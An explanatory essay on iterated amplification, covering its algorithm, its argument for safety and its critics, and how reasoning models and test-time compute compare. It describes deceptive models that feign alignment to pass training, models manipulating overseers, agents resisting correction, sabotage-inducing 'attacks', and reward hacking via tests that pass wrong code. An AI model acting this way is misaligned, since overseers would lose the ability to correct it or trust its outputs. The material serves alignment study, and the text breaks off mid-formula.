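# Iterated amplification and reasoning models: was the idea revived or only absorbed?

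## What was iterated amplification, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do well nor judge when a machine does them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it with others from the mid-2010s, and OpenAI published the main experiments in 2018. In each cycle, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of a model, and a new model learns to give the same answers alone and with less computation. The person then takes on harder questions with the new model's help.

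Interest in iterated amplification returned with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out extended reasoning before they answer. These models use extra computation on each question, and their developers then train them on the output. Some writers conclude from this that iterated amplification is now in use. Whether they are right depends on more than the training cycle, because Christiano wanted a way to make AI systems very capable while keeping them safe.

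### Where a training signal comes from

A model learns by adjusting towards outputs that score well, so it needs a source of scores. This training signal can be a label, a reward or a demonstration to copy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where such a signal could come from. For some tasks it is algorithmic, because a short program can check who won a game of Go. For others it is human, because a person can label a photograph or watch a car and judge whether it drove well.

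Christiano and his co-authors describe some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. They use the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Engineers could train a model to imitate people's opinions of the designs, but those opinions may be far from the best available. They could instead train it on how transport systems turn out, but each new data point takes ten years.

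The usual way around this is to train on a proxy, an easily measured quantity that tends to track what people want. Proxies fail when a model optimizes them too hard. For example, a company might use customer satisfaction ratings as a proxy for long-term benefit to society, but a model trained to maximize the ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the customers who give them. The 2018 paper therefore had two aims. A training signal for very hard tasks would let models learn things they otherwise could not, and it would spare people from training powerful systems on measures that diverge from what they care about.

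Iterated amplification gets its training signal by combining small judgements into large ones. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), this assumes that people can identify the parts of a task they cannot do whole, and that they can do the smallest parts unaided. For example, nobody can think through the defence of a large network all at once, but a security engineer can divide it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might combine. The smallest parts are questions such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

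### The algorithm

Call the human expert H and the model in training X. H is the overseer, the person whose judgement supplies the signal. The expression Amplify^H(X) stands for H and several copies of X working on one question together. A single pass goes like this:

1. H reads a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁ whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers with A₁. H reads the answer, writes Q₂, and carries on for a fixed number k of subquestions.
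3. H combines the subanswers into a final answer A.
4. X trains to produce A from Q directly, with no subquestions in between.

Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification, since H and the copies together should do better than one copy answering alone. The 2018 paper uses a method of amplification called decomposition, which means splitting up questions as these steps do. Step 4 is the distillation, in which X learns to produce the answers that H and the copies gave together, but with less work. The steps then repeat with the improved X.

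For example, a family is choosing between two flats, and X can so far only look up single facts. In the first round, H has to work out the total monthly cost of flat A. H asks X for the rent (£1,150), the heating (£90) and the bus fares (£60), and adds them up to £1,300. X trains on this answer and thousands like it for other flats, until it can read a listing and give the total monthly cost directly.

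In the second round, the question is which flat to take. H asks X for the full cost of each flat, which now takes only one subquestion per flat, and gets £1,300 for A and £1,210 for B. H also asks how far each is from the school, and gets ten minutes for A and thirty-five for B. H decides that saving twenty-five minutes each way matters more to this family than saving £90 a month, and answers A. By training on many such decisions, X learns the arithmetic and also something of how H weighs money against time. No answer key exists for that weighing. It enters the training only through how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers, which is what Christiano and colleagues mean by an implicit objective. In a third round, "which flat?" could itself be a subquestion of "should the family move at all?"

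At first X answers at random, so Amplify^H(X) amounts to H working alone, and X learns only what H can answer unaided. As X improves, so does the amplified system, which gives X better answers to copy. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, without anyone having to work through the full tree of subquestions. With three subquestions to a question and ten levels of splitting, that tree contains 88,573 questions, but each round of training needs only one level of splitting.

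A human cannot carry out millions of these passes, so the 2018 version adds a second model, H', which learns to imitate H. Four processes run at the same time. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer. H' trains on those records. Amplify^H'(X), with H' in place of H, answers far more questions. X trains on those answers. H' needs much less data than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But it needs new data throughout training, because as X improves, H sees new kinds of subanswers, and H' has to learn how H responds to them.

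The tree of subquestions exists only during training. The finished X answers a question directly, and its internal procedure will generally not follow H's steps. Christiano and colleagues chose this deliberately, because even when a problem can be divided into parts, solving them separately is often far more work than solving the problem whole. A model free to find its own shortcuts can avoid that extra work. The drawback for safety is that the system people end up using lacks the steps that a person could have followed and checked.

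Iterated amplification depends on the assumption that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. The collaboration can be inefficient, since X still has something to learn from a team of ten that does only 10 per cent better than one member. The copies can also work one after another and have no office politics. Human organisations outperform individuals without these advantages, so the paper argues that the assumption is likely to hold. This is an argument by analogy, and in 2018 nobody had tested the assumption on a task that mattered.

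### The same loop in games

A very similar procedure already existed for board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. It has an "apprentice", a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead, and an "expert", a search program that plays out thousands of possible continuations before picking one. The apprentice is trained to imitate the expert's moves. The improved apprentice then steers the search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

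They tried it on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Search guided by a trained network beat the same search without one in 97 per cent of games, even though it ran at half the speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search won only 56 per cent of games against the original. Later apprentices, playing without search, also comfortably beat experts from earlier in training, so the network had learned from the search. With each side running 10,000 iterations a move, the finished program won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009.

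AlphaGo Zero, built at Google's AI company DeepMind, arrived at the same method independently and took it much further. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that looks at a Go position and puts out two things: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. A search of 1,600 simulations turns p into better move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides of a game with search switched on, and the rules of Go then settle the winner, z. Training minimises

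l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where the first term pulls the predicted winner towards the actual one, the second pulls the network's instinctive moves towards the moves that search preferred, and the third only keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large.

Elo ratings, which measure playing strength in chess and Go, show how much each half of the loop contributes. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the training as alternating steps of amplification and distillation, and reports a final rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Taken literally, a 2,130-point lead means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, so search still added a great deal of strength at the end of training. But the network alone had also improved, from random play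 to what Ord describes as roughly the level of a human professional. Its final rating was within 90 points of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors.

A day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Christiano posted *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, in which he called the program a proof of concept for his own strategy. If the search were replaced with another way of improving a model that also preserved its good intentions, the same loop might produce a system that is both powerful and safe.

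The one large difference is that AlphaGo Zero has a training signal that iterated amplification lacks. AlphaGo Zero learns from π, which search supplies, and from z, the game's result, which the rules of Go determine regardless of what the network predicts. Iterated amplification has a counterpart to π, the answer that H assembles with X's help, but none to z. A reader commented on Christiano's post that somebody really does win each game of Go, which keeps the network from drifting away from reality. The reply conceded that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the motivation for running experiments.

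### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems from computer science to test whether the loop would work when a model learns largely from its own earlier answers. Each problem came with a set of facts, such as those describing a network of 64 points, and a family of questions about them. The problems all have known solutions, which the researchers withheld from X and used to grade its answers. No human took part; a short hand-written program played H and split up the questions.

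| Task | A typical question | How H splits it | Times H had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after k repeats of a fixed shuffle? | Find where it lands after half the repeats, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a chain of definitions? | Look up x's definition, then ask for the variables in it | 6,000 |
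| Wildcard search | What do the values matching 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |

The shortest-path task shows that even a weak form of amplification can work. To find the first step towards y, H asks X for a step, gets a second candidate by asking again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever X rates as closer to y. This is only slightly better than taking a single answer from X, but it was enough over many rounds.

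X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than an identical model trained on the correct answers. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while X needed H to provide between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions, depending on the task. If H were a paid expert, that many decompositions would be expensive, but nobody could afford tens of millions of labels. The method also took about twice as much computation per question, because Amplify^H'(X) calls X and H' between three and ten times to make each training example.

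Errors could have accumulated during training, because an amplified answer at one level of difficulty depends on several correct answers from the level below. If X is right 99 per cent of the time and H asks three questions, the combined answer is right about 97 per cent of the time, and the loss could grow with each level. Training still stayed stable, partly because of the set-up. H's method of splitting questions was correct by construction, and H returned a question mark whenever the subanswers contradicted each other. The system gave the true answers to the smallest questions, such as whether two points share an edge, instead of sending them to X. The loop had no answer key for the questions it was learning, but it had true facts to start from and a sound method for combining them, neither of which is available to an official comparing transport plans.

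"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" acknowledges several limits of its experiments. They do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. The method is meant for problems without computable answers, but the experiments used problems with them so that success could be measured. X, the model being trained, learned to copy the amplified system's answers. The paper suggests that many serious applications would probably instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximise it. The experiments also used a ready-made set of questions that already covered every subquestion, which in practice a designer would have to construct. OpenAI's announcement described the idea as being in its very early stages.

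### Reasoning models and the parts to look for

The models of 2018 answered in a few symbols, whereas reasoning models write at length. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) divides a reasoning model's output into a chain of thought, which contains false starts, revisions and corrections, followed by a response, which is usually a tidy argument with the final answer.

Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant way of training such models after their initial training on text. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This encourages reward hacking, which means scoring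 well without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function, so an answer earns a reward only if it passes a check.

In the simplest version the model receives a question q, writes an output o, and has its final answer compared with the stored answer y. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

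J(θ) = E[R(o, y)]

the average reward over the training questions and over the model's own attempts at them, where R is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. Nothing in this formula grades the chain of thought. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other checks that can do the same job: running unit tests on a program, passing a proof through a proof checker, looking up a fact in a database, or seeing who won a game. A model can still exploit a weak check, for instance by writing code that passes the tests and is wrong.

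It is fairer to look for each part of iterated amplification separately in reasoning models than to compare them line by line with the 2018 algorithm. *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano's introduction to a series of posts on the subject, presents the proposal as a general outline that different algorithms could fill in. His post on AlphaGo Zero already allowed that a model might be amplified by letting it "think longer" instead of splitting the question.

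Amplification uses more computation or more copies of a model to get better answers than a single quick run would give. Distillation trains a model to produce those better answers with less computation, and that model becomes the starting point for the next round. AlphaGo Zero had both steps, but iterated amplification adds two requirements. Its training signal must not depend on any external objective, so the standard for a good answer comes entirely from how a person divides a question and combines the answers. Amplification and distillation must also each keep a safe model safe, which AlphaGo Zero did not need and which was Christiano's reason for proposing the scheme.

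## Why was it expected to keep the trained system safe?

Christiano argues for safety by induction over rounds of training. The first agent is a person, whom the designers can choose for good judgement and good will. If this first agent is safe, and every round turns a safe agent into a more capable safe agent, then the last agent is safe too, however much more capable it is than the person.

"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this argument. Christiano's early word for it was "benign", which *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses for an agent that acts in accordance with its user's preferences. A benign agent can still be bad at its job. For example, an assistant who books you on the wrong train by accident is benign, unlike one who does it to keep you away from a meeting.

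### The induction, step by step

Christiano set out the argument in March 2017. With Xₙ for the model after n rounds, it has three steps:

1. H, the human overseer, is safe. This needs a careful and well-meaning person who stays that way in an odd job, answering strange questions with the help of machines.
2. If Xₙ is safe, then H working with many copies of Xₙ is also safe, and more capable than Xₙ alone. This needs a way of combining the copies that improves their thinking without giving the group aims that H does not share.
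3. If H and the copies together are safe, then training under their supervision produces a safe Xₙ₊₁. This needs a training signal that captures what the overseer wants. It also needs robustness: on inputs unlike any in training, Xₙ₊₁ may be incompetent but must not turn harmful.

A person judging a model that knows more than they do can miss a harmful plan. In each round of iterated amplification, the overseer is H, the human, working with many copies of the previous model, and together they have far more time to think than the new model gets. Christiano expected this overseer to be smarter than the model in training, and so able to notice such a plan.

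The 2018 experiments trained one X continuously instead of producing a series of separate models, so X helped supervise itself. Christiano had already noticed the danger that X could manipulate the overseer's judgements, which would then reward more manipulation. He suggested that H should sometimes work without X, or consult an older copy of it.

### HCH

If training worked perfectly and went on forever, a model that imitated the amplified system would end up behaving like HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imaginary arrangement. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in 2016, explains it with a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore ask a copy of himself, who can ask another copy, and so on without end. Nobody could build HCH, but it gives designers something definite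 to reason about.

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) divides the safety question in two. The first question, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective. The second, inner alignment, is whether training produces a model that does pursue it. For a model that learns by imitation, the first question becomes whether HCH is safe. Hubinger hopes that a tree made entirely of people will get all its direction from people, whom designers can select and instruct.

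Christiano called HCH the best available definition of a person's "enlightened judgment" but said it had plenty of problems. A reader of the post raised the problem that the tree might settle on a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into repeating it. Even then, every copy of Hugh would be imitating Hugh correctly. Christiano agreed that if questions can lead to further questions forever, the definition allows more than one solution, and that designers would have to rule out the bad ones themselves.

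HCH is also the wrong ideal for the version that Christiano preferred, in which X learns to maximise the overseer's approval. Hubinger shows that this version tends towards a different tree, where people alternate with models that each maximise approval. Such a model can get approval by giving good advice or advice that only sounds good, so reasoning about a tree of sensible people does not cover this version. According to the 2018 paper, many serious applications would probably train on a learned reward of this general kind.

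### Corrigibility

An induction over many rounds needs a property that small errors do not gradually destroy. "X has H's values" is a poor candidate because each round might copy the values slightly wrong, and an agent with slightly wrong values would normally want to keep them and pass them on.

Christiano aimed for corrigibility instead. In his broad use of the word, a corrigible agent helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and keep control of their resources. He argued that such an agent would help fix its own flaws. Even with only a rough idea of H's preferences, it would know that H wants it to understand them better, so it would help H improve that understanding and try to build successors that understand H better. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, rather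 than along a balance beam. He also thought corrigibility would be easy to learn, because a model does not need a subtle theory of human values to predict that people want the off button to work and do not want to be lied to.

The argument does not apply to an agent that accepts correction only because it shares H's long-term goals. If its goals differ from H's even slightly, H becomes an obstacle to the agent's goals, and the agent has a reason to resist correction.

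Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether safety can carry over to a more capable agent. His post *ALBA*, named after an early version of Christiano's scheme, gives the example of a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. A more capable agent can create circumstances that nobody had in mind, where the match may fail. Armstrong thought the proposal was good in practice, but he saw no meaning of "aligned" that was independent of the agent's capability. Corrigibility partly answers this objection, because a corrigible agent would ask H what to do in an unfamiliar situation. But the agent would have to notice that the situation was unfamiliar, and H would have to understand the question.

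Christiano described his account as "not at all formal". He also acknowledged that a model that has learned corrigibility can fail on strange inputs, as it can with anything else it has learned.

### How small failures add up

Suppose that each round preserves the intended behaviour with probability 0.99, that the rounds are independent, and that the behaviour never returns once it is lost. The chance that it survives n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 after ten rounds and about 0.61 after fifty. For a 0.99 chance of surviving fifty rounds, the chance of failure in each round could be at most about 1 in 5,000.

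Treating the rounds as independent is a simplification, because they all share the same people, training method and blind spots. If a single shared flaw determines whether the process fails, it fails in the first round or never, and the chance of success stays near 0.99. Other links between rounds make failure more likely, because a model that has gone wrong helps to supervise its successor, and later models are more capable and so may be harder to check. Corrigibility would help by letting a later round undo an earlier mistake. Nobody has measured the probability for even one round, so 0.61 is not a forecast but an illustration of how quickly small risks can add up.

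The risk of failure also grows within a round, because H consults X many times. If ten decisions each have a 1 per cent chance of being malicious, and any one of them can spoil the result, the result is bad nearly 10 per cent of the time. Christiano proposed to fix this with reliability amplification, which combines several agents that are probably corrigible into a group that is more reliable than any one of them. In his simplest version, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the most popular.

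If each agent fails with a small probability ε, two of the three fail together with a probability of about 3ε², or 3 in 10,000 when ε is 1 per cent. Exactly one fails about 3 per cent of the time. If the group then chose at random, it would follow the bad agent in a third of those cases, and the failure rate would be back at 1 per cent. The vote helps only if the two good agents can recognise good proposals more often than chance.

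The good agents may fail to outvote a bad one. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, good agents that choose different answers can't outvote the bad agent unless they agree on one. A bad agent much cleverer than the others can also sway the discussion, and arguing takes time away from the problem. Christiano hoped the gain in reliability would outweigh the loss of ability. He thought that if it did not, cascading failures could well be fatal to the whole approach.

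Voting doesn't help when every copy fails on the same input. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* calls such an input an attack, and gives the example of a clever argument that would persuade any copy of him to sabotage the work. His proposed fix, security amplification, has the group split a complicated question into simpler ones until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack, so that no copy reads anything complicated enough to contain one.

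The plan needs a measure of complexity, and Christiano tried

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a person inventing questions by various harmless methods would come up with Q. Common, simple questions have a low k. He was sure that this was not the right definition, and offered it to show the shape an argument could take. If the simplest attack has a higher k than the smallest pieces, a group can be harder to attack than its members, and a group of groups harder still.

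Part of this can be tested. Ten people working full time, each writing a question every thirty seconds, would produce about two million questions a year, and Christiano guessed that a deliberate search would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. He thought it fairly safe to assume that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe to assume the same of 10³⁰. He later concluded that the splitting procedure he had in mind could not provide security on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

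### Can safe parts make an unsafe whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the amplification step in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room holds a conversation. He worried that the person inside has no influence over what the room says, and could not even use it to order the meal they want. In the same way, the members of a group cannot apply their good intentions to something that only the group as a whole understands.

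Yudkowsky imagined helpers who each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and able to reach algebra by the evening. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. No helper has enough time to understand it. Yudkowsky argued that if the group succeeds anyway, the helpers must in effect be running a program they do not understand, and they cannot tell whether it is using the method for good or ill.

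In replies published inside Yudkowsky's text, Christiano agrees that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, and says he had not meant that they do. He thinks misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search for whatever achieves some result. The plan was to begin with weak agents that contain no harmful search, combine them without introducing any, and repeat.

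This replaces a false premise with one that could be true, but Christiano had no way to check it. *Universality and security amplification* shows how easily it could fail. Suppose the group asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question is harmless, but together they create a system that pursues a fixed guess about the user's values even if the user objects. Ideas could also spread through the group simply because they are good at spreading. Christiano concluded that, besides good sense, H would need to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and he was counting on theoretical progress to supply that knowledge.

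Yudkowsky saw promise in imitation. Ordinary training can reward a program for solving a Rubik's cube, but it cannot easily reward the program for doing nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no hidden behavior that the person lacks. But imitating a Go master so closely that scholars cannot tell the difference is harder than beating the master, so a model that could imitate people exactly might already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky thought that the safety of an inexact imitation would depend on how it differed from the person. Most of the protection would remain if the copy were known to differ from Christiano only in being slightly less intelligent, but it would be lost if the copy had merely passed for human in a test, because such a copy could hide anything that people cannot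 detect.

Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He relied instead on informed oversight, in which the overseer can see both an action and how the trained system arrived at it, and on training that prevents the worst failures. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced" that he was doomed.

### What X might learn during distillation

Training selects for behaviour, whatever the reasons behind it. One model may copy the overseer's answers because giving those answers is its aim. Another may have a different aim and copy the answers in order to get through training. Both score the same until the second has a chance to act differently. Hubinger calls the second model's behaviour deception and treats it as the central risk to inner alignment.

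He considers two defences for the imitation version. The first is for H and the copies to inspect X whenever there is a change in the system X is copying, using adversarial attacks and tools that show what happens inside the network. This inspection may come too late, because a model that is already deceptive can hide the evidence. The second is to train X throughout on the overseer's estimate of how likely X is to cause a catastrophe. This could steer X away from deception before it starts, but it could also teach X to pass inspections without being safe.

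Hubinger suggests that the overseer might check for myopia, a simpler property than honesty. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, and ignores the output's consequences. If an overseer could verify that a model was myopic, it would not need to catch each deceptive thought.

Hubinger also finds a weakness in the idea of the smarter overseer. The overseer is at least as strong as any system X has learned to copy, but X may become stronger than that system by finding a more efficient way to do the same work. He thinks X must do some of this for training to be practical. Christiano and colleagues let X find such shortcuts to save computation, but the shortcuts could remove the overseer's advantage, which was supposed to keep X in check.

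In adversarial training against worst-case failures, an adversary searches for inputs on which the trained system behaves unacceptably, and training then penalises that behaviour. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger adopts Christiano's requirements for a usable standard of "acceptable". People should be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard training problem much harder. In the relaxed method, the adversary may describe a kind of situation instead of producing the exact input, which might be impossible to construct in advance.

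Researchers first tried adversarial training for this purpose on small problems. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) used a text generator with a filter meant to block continuations in which someone gets hurt. People, some using a software tool, looked for injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers trained the filter on what they found. A reader can recognise an injury in a story but not judge a plan that only a superhuman model understands, so the method would still need an amplified overseer to judge the examples.

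Imitation does have an advantage here, because a model that learns by copying gains little from fooling its helpers, while one trained to win approval has more to gain. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, rates how likely a main model is to exploit the helper models that train or check it, and describes the ratings as subjective. It gives imitative iterated amplification a high ability to exploit its helpers, a low incentive to do so, and a medium risk overall. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets a medium ability, a high incentive and a high risk.

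### Can people split up hard thinking?

The safety argument fails if decomposition does not work. H and the copies can supervise a stronger model only if working together makes them stronger, and some thinking may not divide into parts. Hubinger's example is flashes of insight, which a tree of people might be unable to reproduce.

A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked Christiano what could be achieved by a limited tree of people, with ten levels, in which each person works for one day and can pass down ten questions. Such a tree would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity if people could also pass along references to one another's work, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. The reader answered that nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day. Adding more people does not obviously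 help with an idea that takes one person a month to absorb. Yudkowsky doubted that people of somewhat below-average intelligence, living for one day each, would ever invent the wheel.

Splitting questions into small pieces for security makes it harder to preserve skills that people cannot explain. Translators, for example, often cannot say how they translate, so they cannot pass the skill on in parts. If no one may read a whole French sentence, the translation suffers, and after enough rounds the group may know no French. Larger pieces would preserve the skill but leave more room for attacks. Christiano accepted the loss. He hoped, but did not know, that even an overseer limited to simple questions could reach any level of intelligence if enough copies worked together.

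### What Christiano promised

In March 2017 Christiano thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that his basic strategy could eventually train safe and state-of-the-art agents. He had not formalised the claims that every agent in the series would be safe and that the last would match the best available systems, and he was unsure that anyone could. His largest technical doubt was whether training could be made robust enough to prevent harmful behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

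The goal was also limited. Christiano meant to prevent AI systems from deliberately acting against people, but a well-meaning system could still make a catastrophic mistake. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) adds that success would leave humans in control without ensuring that they used it well. A dictatorship or a foolish government would still be possible, which Zhu considered better than extinction.

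The plan required low overhead, because developers under competitive pressure would not use a safe method that was far slower than an unsafe one. Christiano gave 20 per cent as an example of an acceptable overhead. Making training safe would add 10 per cent, and so would an overseer that costs a thousand times as much as the model but is needed only once in 10,000 calls. He told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the method.

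Christiano therefore offered a conditional argument and a list of research problems, and he told Yudkowsky in 2018 that he did not think anyone was claiming to be done. The training cycle never came with a guarantee of safety. A developer who uses it without solving those problems is skipping the work that might have produced such a guarantee, which Christiano estimated had at best an even chance of succeeding.

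## Is letting a model think longer a form of amplification?

Christiano used the word "amplification" in two senses. In the broad sense, it means any procedure that makes an agent more capable. Splitting up questions was his leading candidate, but letting a model think longer also counts. The narrow sense comes from the 2018 algorithm, in which a person splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model, and combines the answers. The argument for safety relied on the narrow sense, because it required a well-meaning person to direct the work and pieces small enough for that person to inspect.

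Test-time compute is computation that a model uses on a question after its training is over. Developers use it in five main ways:

| Method | What happens to the question | What comes out | Separate subquestions? | What each run of the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of thought | One run reasons about it at length | The answer at the end | Only as steps in one text | The question and everything written so far |
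| Many samples with selection | Many runs answer it independently | The most common or best-rated answer | No | The question, but not the other attempts |
| Repeated revision | The model answers, reviews its work and tries again | A revised answer | No | The question and the earlier attempts |
| Tree search | Runs extend several partial solutions, and a scorer picks which to continue | The best finished solution | No, the branches are alternatives | The question and one branch |
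| Delegation | One model splits it up and gives the parts to subagents, which are further runs of the same model or another | An answer assembled from the parts | Yes | Usually one part |

### Thinking longer and trying again

A chain of thought can contain the same kinds of steps as H's work in the 2018 scheme, since the model may pose a subquestion, answer it and use the result. But these steps all happen in a single run, so an early mistake or misleading argument stays in the model's context until the end. By contrast, each copy of X in the 2018 scheme received its subquestion without the discussion that led to it.

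Forcing a model to think longer achieves little. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, kept models going by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to finish. On AIME 2024, 30 hard problems from a school mathematics contest, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 28.3 to 30 per cent after one "Wait" and gained nothing from another. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 15.6 to 18.9 per cent after two. A third model, r1-distill-Qwen-32B, stayed at 77.8 per cent and repeated its previous answer about 98 per cent of the time. Some answers went back and forth, as when a model wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after the next.

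Longer thinking does help when a model learns it in training. Wu points to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose chains of thought grew longer during reinforcement learning while its accuracy rose. But length is a poor guide to ability when comparing models. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the model of that name scored 81.8 per cent on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, using an average of 36,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.1 per cent with 18,000. A person could in principle follow a chain of 36,000 tokens, but it is roughly 27,000 words long and would take nearly two hours to read, and the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

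When a developer takes many samples instead, the model starts afresh each time and something has to choose among the results. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing. Self-consistency takes the most common answer, and best-of-n takes the one that a scoring model rates highest. Let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the next most likely one. Self-consistency needs a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², while best-of-n needs a number proportional to 1/Δ. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and its most common wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.1. About 600 samples are then enough for a 95 per cent chance of success with self-consistency, and about 60 are enough with best-of-n if the scoring model always rates the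 correct answer highest.

Real scorers are worse than that, but they can still recover much of the gain. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. A single attempt at each problem solved 67.0 per cent of them. With eight attempts, at least one was correct for 79.0 per cent, and a selector that could not see the hidden tests chose a correct one for 76.4 per cent. More attempts would raise the selector's upper limit above 79.0 per cent, but would not help with problems that the model has no chance of solving.

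*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), a comparison by the technology company OPPO, found that revision and tree search did worse than plain resampling. It tested GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web and reading files. The ordinary agent answered 92 correctly. Choosing the best of four complete attempts raised this to 104, while a tree search of the same width got 92. Reflecting after every step got 91, and reflecting only after steps that a scoring model rated very poorly got 93. The tree search relied on a model to judge unfinished work, and those judgements were not accurate enough to guide it. By contrast, the network that guided AlphaGo Zero's search had learned to judge positions from the results of real games.

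None of these methods divides a question into parts. But H's method for the shortest-path task in 2018 also included choosing the better of two candidates, so a definition of amplification that excludes sampling would exclude part of Christiano's own demonstration. In that demonstration, though, the choice was part of a larger plan that a person had written for dividing the problem.

### Recursive language models

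Delegation is the closest of the five to the 2018 algorithm. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system that answers questions about a text too long for a model to read at once. The text is stored in a programming environment, and the main model, called the root, sees only its length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest. The root then works in a loop:

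1. It writes code that looks at part of the text or cuts it into pieces.
2. The code can send any piece to another model, along with a question about it.
3. The environment stores the answers and shows the root a shortened printout.
4. The root writes more code, or marks a result as final.

For example, suppose the text is 5,000 letters to a railway company and the question is which complaint is most common. The root can write a few lines of code that send each letter to a model, ask for the letter's main complaint, and count the answers. No model has to read more than one letter at a time, and the counting is ordinary arithmetic.

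The human expert, H, had a similar restriction in 2018. H and its imitator H' saw only questions and answers, while X, the model being trained, could read all the facts of a problem. Christiano and colleagues hoped that an expert could split up a question about a hundred-page design document while looking only at small parts of it. In a recursive language model, the root splits up the question in this way. A person can follow the process, at least in outline, because the code shows which pieces go where and what happens to the answers.

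*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design and gives a precise way to compare it with a long chain of thought. Let x be everything written so far, and let Π(x) be the part that the model reads before its next step. The function must satisfy

Π(Π(x)) = Π(x)

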